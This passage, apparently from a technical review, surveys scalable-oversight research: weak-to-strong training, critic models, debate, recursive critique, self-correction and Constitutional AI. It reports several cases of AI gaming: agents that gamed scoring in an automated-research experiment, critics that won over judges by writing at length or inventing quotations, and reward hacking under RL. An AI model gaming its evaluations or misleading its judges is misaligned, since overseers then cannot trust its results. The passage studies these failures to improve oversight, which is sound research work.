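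Part of the problem comes from selecting the highest score. Suppose 100 equally good methods each receive a PGR with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 0.075 too high. Errors of this size can easily arise. If the supervisor and ceiling are 10 percentage points apart, an error of 0.3 points in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.03. Scoring the winner again on the same items would not reveal an advantage that came from those items. Each score also influences what an agent tries next, so the search can gradually adapt to the test set even if no single submission does.

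*AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents. In those experiments, choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

Other evidence suggests that the bias is often small. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents search for good models on eight tasks, including reward modelling, for up to several hundred iterations. The agents saw only their scores on a validation set, but their results on data they never saw improved almost in step with those scores. Agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a submission had beaten the previous best, which suggests that they were mostly finding large, real differences between methods.

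The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the actual validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. This matters for the April experiment because its agents also gamed the scoring in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted, although Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected this.

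Selection alone probably cannot explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the 0.94 on mathematics also suggests that much of the gain was real. The exact figure is much less certain. Choosing the final method first, then scoring it once on new data, would give a more reliable figure.

### Scored problems and open-ended research

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training partly because it has a single objective score. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like this crisp, in contrast to the fuzzy tasks common in alignment research. Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents that can evaluate fuzzier research. The methods would have to work where nobody can calculate PGR, and the code and production tests raised doubts about that kind of transfer.

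Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed up in August 2026 with *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which agents developed training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on held-out benchmarks and larger models. These results support automated research on problems that have a good metric, but they are not evidence about weak supervision.

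Agents have done much worse without such a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, managed all the engineering, but the reviewers rated their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and later models may do better. The agents' weaknesses included judging when they had adequately answered a question and when to abandon an approach. In the April experiment, the PGR server gave agents much of the information they needed for both decisions.

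## Critics that help a weaker judge

Filtering and reweighting weak labels can reduce the harm from a supervisor's mistakes, but the supervisor still makes them. A critic can prevent some of these mistakes by giving the supervisor an easier question.

Saunders and colleagues used a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as one of their test tasks. The model has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a long formula holds. A clause holds if at least one of its three parts does. In one example, the model's answer made g true and both a and f false. The critique pointed to the clause "not g, or f, or a". A judge can look up those three values, see that the clause fails and reject the answer without reading the rest of the formula.

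This makes it easier to reject wrong answers than to confirm right ones. Even if the critique is mistaken, the answer may have a flaw in another clause, so a judge who accepts an answer is relying on the critic to have found any serious flaw. Some questions also don't break down into easier ones. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, which may raise complex economic questions that may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

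### Finding flaws in summaries

Most of the work was on summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as its setting. The researchers collected over 6,000 questions with human-written summaries, then had people criticise the model's summaries, rate its critiques and write revisions. One model was trained on all of these tasks, so any information it has about a mistake when it writes a summary should also be available when it critiques one.

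To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers asked people to find as many flaws as possible in a summary. Some people also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. This group found about 50% more flaws. They edited only about 15% of the critiques they took from the model, so they may have accepted some bad ones.

The researchers checked this with summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when people had help and 73% when they did not, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. However, most of the additional flaws people found with help were minor. The task was also fairly easy for people, who needed ten minutes at most, so the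 experiment doesn't show how much critics help with work that people can hardly judge.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model's critiques mention all the problems it can detect. They compared three measures:

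- **Generator (G):** the quality of a single answer from the model.
- **Discriminator (D):** the model writes N answers and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. The measure is the quality of the answer it rates least likely to be flawed.
- **Critique (C):** the model writes N answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. The measure is the quality of the answer with the least serious valid criticism.

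Choosing the best of N answers puts all three on the same scale, because each is then measured by the quality of an answer from the same generator. The main experiments used N = 2. Suppose the selected answer is compared with one of the same two answers, picked at random. A perfect selector's choice beats the worse answer and ties with itself, so its win rate is 75% if a tie counts as half a win. Choosing blindly gives 50%. If the discriminator scored 62% and the critiques 56%, the gap would be six percentage points.

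On summaries and 3-SAT, D was higher than C. The models could apparently tell that some answers were flawed even when they did not write a critique that a person would accept. For summaries, this gap stayed about the same as the models grew. On addition and a set of reading questions, C was higher than D, so the gap depends on the task.

The gap on summaries might also arise because the discriminator picks up on a writing style that often goes with flawed summaries, without detecting any particular flaw. But the method gives critiques an advantage, because a model can offer a low-confidence criticism and leave a person to reject it. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one. Showing the judge the model's estimate of whether an answer is flawed would provide some of the missing information, but no way to check it.

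### Training a critic on inserted bugs

OpenAI applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it on code written by ChatGPT, as follows:

1. A contractor adds subtle bugs to the code and describes each one as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
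2. The same contractor rates three model-written critiques and one based on the contractor's own description.
3. As in ordinary RLHF, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic against it.

Inserting the bugs gives the contractor at least one known flaw to judge the critiques by. When the researchers used only unaltered code, the contractors agreed less often about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics did much worse.

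A critic that makes more claims will catch more bugs but will also tend to invent more. CriticGPT manages this trade-off with a search over possible critiques. The search makes the critic quote a passage of the code, called a highlight, before each comment. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, extends each in four more ways, and carries on until it has 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

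reward + λ × number of highlights,

where λ is the bonus for each highlighted passage. Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.0 and two highlights, and another has a reward of 0.4 and five highlights. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search picks the short critique. With λ at 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one, which is likely to miss fewer bugs and invent more. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting is best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings, and train a model on it, for every setting.

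Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when ChatGPT had made the bugs naturally, and in more than 80% when the bugs had been inserted. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but some didn't know the software libraries involved. The study compared the models with the people who label ChatGPT's training data, and McAleese and colleagues expected that some programmers could beat the models.

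In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams caught many more serious problems than contractors working alone, and about as many as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT but more than unaided contractors, so people evidently removed some of the false claims but not all.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference reflects both its skill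 at picking out bad answers and the effect of its critiques on reviewers, which could include persuading some of them to give a lower rating.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they did not train a new ChatGPT on labels from people who had used the critic. They also warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which is a serious concern for weak-to-strong training because students tend to learn systematic errors.

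### A code reviewer in everyday use

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a trained critic to review every pull request, or proposed code change, within the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe training it as part of the company's Codex coding models. Unlike CriticGPT, which was given only a question and a short piece of code, this critic can search the whole codebase and run the code. These abilities helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

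They deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that keeps raising false alarms. They wanted it to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment about a possible crash is 60% likely to be right and would save 120 minutes. Checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The expected benefit is 72 − 10 − 6 = 56 minutes. A comment about a typo might be 95% likely to be right, but it would save only 2 minutes and take 3 to check. Its expected benefit is 1.9 − 3 − 0.75, a loss of almost 2 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out.

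Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from a critic used during training than from one whose comments developers read, because the aim in training is to catch as many mistakes as possible. They recommend separate critics for the two jobs. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive critic might write cautious or stylised code that is harder for people to review.

In October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written alone, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code. Developers evidently found many comments worth acting on, though an author can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

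The same model writes and reviews the code, so this is self-critique on a large scale. If the model misses a bug both when writing and when reviewing, it makes no comment, and the acceptance rate doesn't reveal the problem. Trębacz and colleagues compare comments on Codex's code with comments on human code partly to watch for this, and think the reviewer has remained similarly effective on both. In a separate test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, but as they reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not measure bugs that everyone had missed.

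### Debate as a source of weak labels

CriticGPT's developers did not train a student on the improved labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) did so with small models in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, so each acts as the other's critic. Here, two copies of Qwen-14B debated whether a proposed answer was correct. The first argued for it, the second argued against it and criticised the first's argument, and the first replied.

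The weak supervisor, Qwen-7B, learned from correctly labelled questions with the debate added to each. The researchers trained four such supervisors, each on different debates about the same questions, and averaged their predictions to get the weak labels. The student, Qwen-14B, then trained on these labels.

| Dataset | Supervisor without debate | Strong ceiling | PGR, plain fine-tuning | PGR, one supervisor with debate | PGR, four supervisors with different debates |
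|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 93.4% | 44% | 50% | 76% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 89.9% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 89.8% | 30% | 39% | 57% |
| Anthropic HH (human preferences) | 48.8% | 50.8% | 35% | 35% | 70% |

The gains in performance gap recovered (PGR) look large because the supervisor and ceiling model were so close in accuracy. On SciQ, debate raised the student's accuracy from 91.5% to 92.6%. The result on Anthropic HH means very little, since guessing would score about 50% and even the ceiling model barely did better.

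Most of the improvement came from using several debates. A single supervisor with one debate added at most 9 points of PGR. Training four supervisors on the same debate helped only slightly more, so the benefit came from the variety of arguments. Debates longer than three turns brought no further gain, and Qwen-14B had trouble following them.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had already proposed a similar scheme for SciQ, in which the weak model labels each answer after reading both sides' final arguments. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) uses no weak labeller and instead trains models on the reasoning behind judgements of debates. This raised the average accuracy of two models that answer questions about images by 6.8 and 4.3 points. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model extracted that reasoning, and its ability may account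 for some of the gain.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to check, another critic could criticise it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each further level is easier to judge than the one below. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice exam questions. At the next level, a participant compared two people's answers and reasoning, then chose an answer. At the level above, another participant also saw two of these comparisons, and so on.

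| Level | English reading | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| Critique | 58.1% | 82.5% |
| Critique of critiques | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| One level higher | 67.2% | 93.8% |

People at the higher levels had more of other people's work to draw on, so Wen and colleagues compared the results with majority votes that took about the same total effort. A critique of critiques takes roughly as much work as five separate answers. In mathematics, a vote among five answers scored 81.8%, well below the 90.6% for critiques of critiques. But a vote among simple critiques did much better than a vote among answers. The critique of critiques clearly beat it in only one of the five tasks, mathematics, and in the other four the difference was less than two of the 64 questions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining several opinions, which a vote also does.

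The researchers then had people judge answers and critiques written by AI models, on questions that most participants found too hard. On difficult mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone, 69% after reading answers from Qwen2.5-72B and 70% after also reading its critiques. With another level of critiques, their score fell to 66%. The highest level also lowered accuracy with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, in both mathematics and English. When AI models also did the judging, they were noticeably weak at the higher levels. So far, there is some support for one extra level of critique, but little reason to expect that people could keep adding levels to supervise ever more capable models.

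### Persuasive critics

All of these methods could fail if the critic is better at persuading the judge than at finding flaws. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who cannot evaluate an answer may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a sound critique of a bad one.

Some evidence suggests that persuasion can help the judge, at least when both sides have an advocate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had expert models debate in front of less informed judges. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% in simple baselines. More persuasive debaters helped judges identify the truth. But the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, so part of the benefit came from the passages they quoted. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging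 Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what separates success from failure when nothing is hidden. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the strong model defends its own solution without a critic. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique gave nearly all of this benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

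With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference to the judge's score. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the work less often when it had a critic. In one pair, with both models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the judge did its own verification in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A judge that behaves this way would have little protection against a critic that was trying to mislead it.

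These results come from only five pairs. The scoring measure, macro-F1, can also change simply because a judge accepts more or fewer answers overall. After a reader raised this second problem, Elasky and colleagues acknowledged it in a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?* and reported that debate still did better on a measure that corrects for it.

A critic trained by reinforcement learning to persuade a fixed judge has a much stronger incentive to exploit that judge than the critics of Elasky and colleagues, which weren't trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that such a critic soon won almost every time by writing at great length, but that a limit of 150 words or fewer kept the judge reliable. When the judge was weakened further, even critics under a word limit succeeded by inventing quotations from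 the answer.

Developers can check for these problems before they rely on a critic. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic recognises correct answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first test needs questions with known answers. For tasks that nobody can mark, developers would have to assume that a critic that passes this test is just as honest and accurate.

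## Revising an answer after self-critique

A model can also revise its own answer after reading a critique of it. No judge reviews the critique first, and the model's weights do not change. This makes revision easy to try, but it means no person can reject a mistaken critique before the model uses it.

### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model play every role, using three prompts:

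1. The model answers the request.
2. It reads its answer and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt show it how to point to a specific passage and propose a concrete change.
3. It writes a new answer, with all the earlier answers and feedback still in view.

The model repeats the second and third steps until its feedback indicates that the answer is good enough, for at most four rounds. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. In its feedback, it called the loop slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it then used in the revision.

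The gains depended heavily on the task. GPT-4 preferred its revised conversational replies to the originals 74.6% of the time. The share of programs it managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

In mathematics, the model rarely noticed its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although about a quarter of them were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed revisions in mathematics and programming. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The model failed to carry out good feedback in only 6%.

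Extra rounds of revision helped less and less. In a task where the model had to include 20 to 30 given concepts in its text, average coverage rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one round, then to 46.7% after the second and 49.7% after the third. Many rounds aimed at a fixed score can also lead to reward hacking.

### When revision raises accuracy

Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right at first. Revision spoils a share h of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. Then

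new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r.

With a = 0.8 and r = 0.2, revision repairs 4% of all answers. If h is 0.06, it spoils 4.8%, and accuracy falls to 79.2%. If h is 0.04, it spoils 3.2%, and accuracy rises to 80.8%. The break-even point is

h = r(1 − a)/a,

which is 5% here. A good model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. At a = 0.95 and the same r, it breaks even only if it spoils about 1% of its right answers, and even a model that spoiled none would gain just one point.

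In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted how many wrong answers five recent models repaired, and how many right answers they spoiled, when revising without outside feedback. The shares below are calculated from those counts. SAT is a logic puzzle of the same kind as 3-SAT, BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions.

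| Model and task | First accuracy (a) | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (h) | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam multiple choice | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |

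On Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, a model can check its answer against each clause, so it rarely changes a correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek changed most of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because few of its answers had been correct at first. Some of the newly correct answers were probably luck, since a model that switches between multiple-choice options will sometimes land on the right one. Across the BBEH tasks, gains were larger where two other language models rated the answers as easier to check.

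A model could also revise only the answers in which it has low confidence. Suppose, in the first example with h = 0.06, that these include 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Revision then corrects 2.4% of all answers and spoils about 1%, so accuracy rises to 81.4% instead of falling. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, looked for cases where this would work, using models of up to 12 billion parameters. Only one of 25 combinations of model and task looked promising, and there selective revision raised accuracy on held-out questions by only half a point. The smallest models' confidence did not predict their errors well enough, while the larger models seldom changed an answer when reconsidering it.

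### Earlier gains that relied on correct answers

The best-known negative result comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Earlier studies had reported large gains in reasoning from self-correction, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the model never got a chance to change it. This sets h to zero, so revision can only help. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with that signal and then without it:

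| Model and task | First answer | Revised, stopping once correct | Two rounds with no outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, priced at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When told to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation. That instruction assumes there is a problem, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral ones. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% when it was asked to verify its answer. The wording therefore explains some of the lost accuracy, but no wording improved accuracy.

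Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in Self-Refine's test of writing a text that includes a given set of concepts. The first prompt lacked a clear instruction to use every concept, but the feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts without revision, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

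### Detecting an error and repairing it

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. Li (2026) tested this more closely in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, using three older models' wrong answers to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li checked whether each model could recognise that its solution was wrong, find the faulty step and, separately, correct the solution.

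| Model | First accuracy | Errors detected | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 81.5% of 168 | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10.1% of 148 | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 56.7% of 30 | 16.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected far more errors than it detected, probably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even when the model has not noticed a mistake. Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

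DeepSeek-Chat made the fewest errors and repaired the smallest share of them. Li suggests that a stronger model's remaining errors are "deeper", meaning that they more often lie in how it understood the problem than in its arithmetic. If so, r falls as a rises, which puts good models at a further disadvantage. On these figures, GPT-3.5 could spoil up to 14% of its right answers without becoming less accurate overall, but DeepSeek-Chat could spoil only about 1%. The evidence for the lower repair rate is thin, though, because it comes from five repairs out of 30.

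Telling GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku which step they had themselves identified as faulty roughly halved their repair rates, but DeepSeek-Chat made eight repairs instead of five. A wrong guess about the faulty step could easily have distracted a model from the real error.

### Noticing errors while reasoning

Newer models often correct themselves before they finish answering. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used another model to insert an error in that text, and then let the original model continue. In one case, the altered text put overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with that figure, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and recalculated.

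DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1 to reason at length. R1 scored 96.4% on GSM8K normally and 89.3% with planted errors. Llama 3.3 70B, which its developers do not present as a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. So models can recover from some planted errors without special training, but R1 did so much more often. Silver and colleagues caution that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, because the model would have been unlikely to write them.

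Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found evidence supporting that caution in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three smaller models derived from R1. On GSM8K problems, the R1-based models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion but still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, without mentioning any correction. This also happened when the researchers hid the question, which makes it less likely that the models simply solved the problem again.

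The models rarely made this silent recovery from their own errors. The smallest R1-based model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of ordinary GSM8K problems, and its final answer was correct in only about one in nine of those cases. A model that recovers well from planted errors may therefore still fail to correct most of its own.

To study the mechanism, Phan and colleagues recorded the models' internal activations while the models wrote correct final answers, some after sound reasoning and some after a planted error. A linear probe separated the two groups almost perfectly. The difference between the groups' average activations gives a direction that the researchers call the *critique vector*. When they translated it into words, the closest matches included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait".

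They then changed the models' behaviour by adding a multiple of this vector to each activation x as the model wrote:

x → x + αv.

Adding the vector (α = 1) led the models to find about 5 percentage points more of the errors in a set of worked mathematics solutions, while subtracting it (α = −1) led them to find fewer. The effect was larger on GSM8K problems with planted errors, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added and fell to just above 50% with it subtracted. This is good evidence that the direction influences error correction rather than merely correlating with it.

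On ordinary problems the gains were usually small, and Qwen3-4B with the vector added sometimes rejected correct solutions. The vector may represent a general tendency to doubt, which would raise both r and h. Making a model more critical of itself helps only if it mainly doubts its wrong answers.

### Revisions that only repair the format

Reasoning models can also do badly when prompted to revise. In *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026), one round of Self-Refine doubled GPT-4o's accuracy on Game of 24 from 17% to 34%, left o3-mini's at 87% and cut DeepSeek-R1's from 84.7% to 52.0%. The game is to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. Answers are easy to check, so R1's drop seems to contradict the pattern that Stav and colleagues found. When R1 restated the task and its rules before revising, its accuracy was 85.7%, no worse than that of its first answers.

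With another revision method in the same study, o3-mini's score on this game fell from 87% to 0%. The drop is more likely to have occurred because the scoring program could no longer read the format of the revised answers than because the model lost its ability to do arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues studied this problem directly. Programs that mark benchmarks have to find the final answer in a model's text, and they count an answer they cannot find as wrong. If the first attempt runs out of space before stating its answer and the revision states it, the result looks like a repaired error. The total change in accuracy is therefore

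change among answers readable both times + correct answers that became readable − correct answers that became unreadable.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, revision raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score by 14.5 points. Less than one point of that gain came from questions where both the original and revised answers were readable. Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, gained between 8 and 27.5 points on five tests, and the net change among readable answers was zero every time.

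The first term could miss some real corrections, since a model might change its answer and fix its format in the same revision. To check, the researchers kept the existing reasoning from some of the smaller models and forced each response to end with a readable answer. The 14.5-point gain shrank to 5.3 points. Across the eight cases with the most unreadable answers, forcing a readable answer closed 55% to 100% of the gap between the total change and the change among readable answers. Format repair evidently accounts for most of the apparent improvement in these tests, but perhaps not all of it.

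Format problems can also make revision look harmful. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model lost 21.3 points on GSM8K after revising when its prompts often caused answers to be cut short, but only 1.7 with better prompts and more space to answer. Revision also had real effects on readable answers. It improved the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to trivia questions by 3 points and made the two smallest models' answers worse in five of six tests. Stav and colleagues counted repaired and spoiled answers but did not separate out changes in format, so some of the repairs they counted could also be format repairs.

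### Critique compared with votes, tests and tools

One round of critique and revision takes three calls to a model, enough to generate three separate answers for a majority vote instead. Huang and colleagues found that a vote among three GPT-3.5 answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%. With a slightly later version of the model, one round of self-critique lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1%. Voting was also more accurate than debate, in which several copies of the model read and respond to one another's answers, scoring 85.3% to debate's 83.2% with six responses and 88.2% to 83.0% with nine.

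Revising solutions before voting on them can improve accuracy. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions, put each through four rounds of critique and revision, and then took a vote among the results. With the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, this scored 58.0% on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 81.6% with revision and 79.0% without.

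Each round involves rewriting the solution, criticising it and correcting it, so the method takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls, against eight for the simple vote. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of initial samples but not the total computation. Without the critiques, the small model still scored 55.6%, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated rewriting, some of which may have been format repair.

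Where a test or tool can check the answer, it is usually a better source of feedback than the model's own opinion. If a program passes its tests, the model can leave it unchanged, which keeps h close to zero. If it fails, the error message gives the model something specific to fix. Running the tests also tends to take much less compute than another call to a large model. But the tests have to cover what the user wants, or the model will keep wrong programs that pass. Calculators and search engines can check arithmetic and facts in a similar way. Even a signal that indicates only that an answer is wrong is valuable. With such a signal, Self-Refine's gain on mathematics rose from almost nothing to more than 5 points.

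Self-critique has fewer alternatives on tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer and a vote among different texts makes little sense. In a test by Madaan and colleagues, people compared one revised output with four unrevised ones from ChatGPT and preferred the revised output to all four. Allowing four unrevised attempts makes the computation on each side more equal, although the feedback prompts may again have told the model more about what the task required than the first prompt did.

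## Training a model on revisions guided by critiques

Revising an answer takes extra calls to the model every time someone uses it. Developers can avoid those calls by training the model on answers it has revised in response to critiques, so that its first answer is more like a revised one. The risk is that a bad critique does lasting damage, because training on the resulting revision changes the model's weights.

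### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started from a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They wrote 16 short principles about harmful content, which they called a constitution. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi:

1. The model drafts a response that recommends an app for the job.
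2. A prompt based on one of the principles asks it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the draft. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the response, which now advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the original question and the revised response. They leave out the draft and the critique.

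The model critiqued and revised its answer to each of about 183,000 prompts four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers added ordinary helpful answers to the training data so that the new model would stay useful.

The critiques may have contributed little. When Bai and colleagues skipped them and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. The revision prompt already included an instruction to remove harmful content, which was probably most of the guidance the model needed.

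In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and another model estimates which one better fits a principle. These estimates and human comparisons of helpfulness are used to train a reward model, which then provides the reward for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Unlike fine-tuning on revisions, which gives the model fixed examples to imitate, this stage scores the responses the model currently gives. Crowd workers found the resulting models significantly less harmful than models trained only with the first stage. Too much of this training led to reward hacking, with overly harsh replies or stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

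### Why imitating corrections was not enough

The same approach works badly for teaching a model to correct its own reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt mathematics problems twice, with a prompt in between suggesting that the first solution might contain an error. They fine-tuned the model on the cases where it had corrected a wrong answer, and compared this with SCoRe, their own reinforcement learning method. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

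| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Same, plus examples where both attempts were right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

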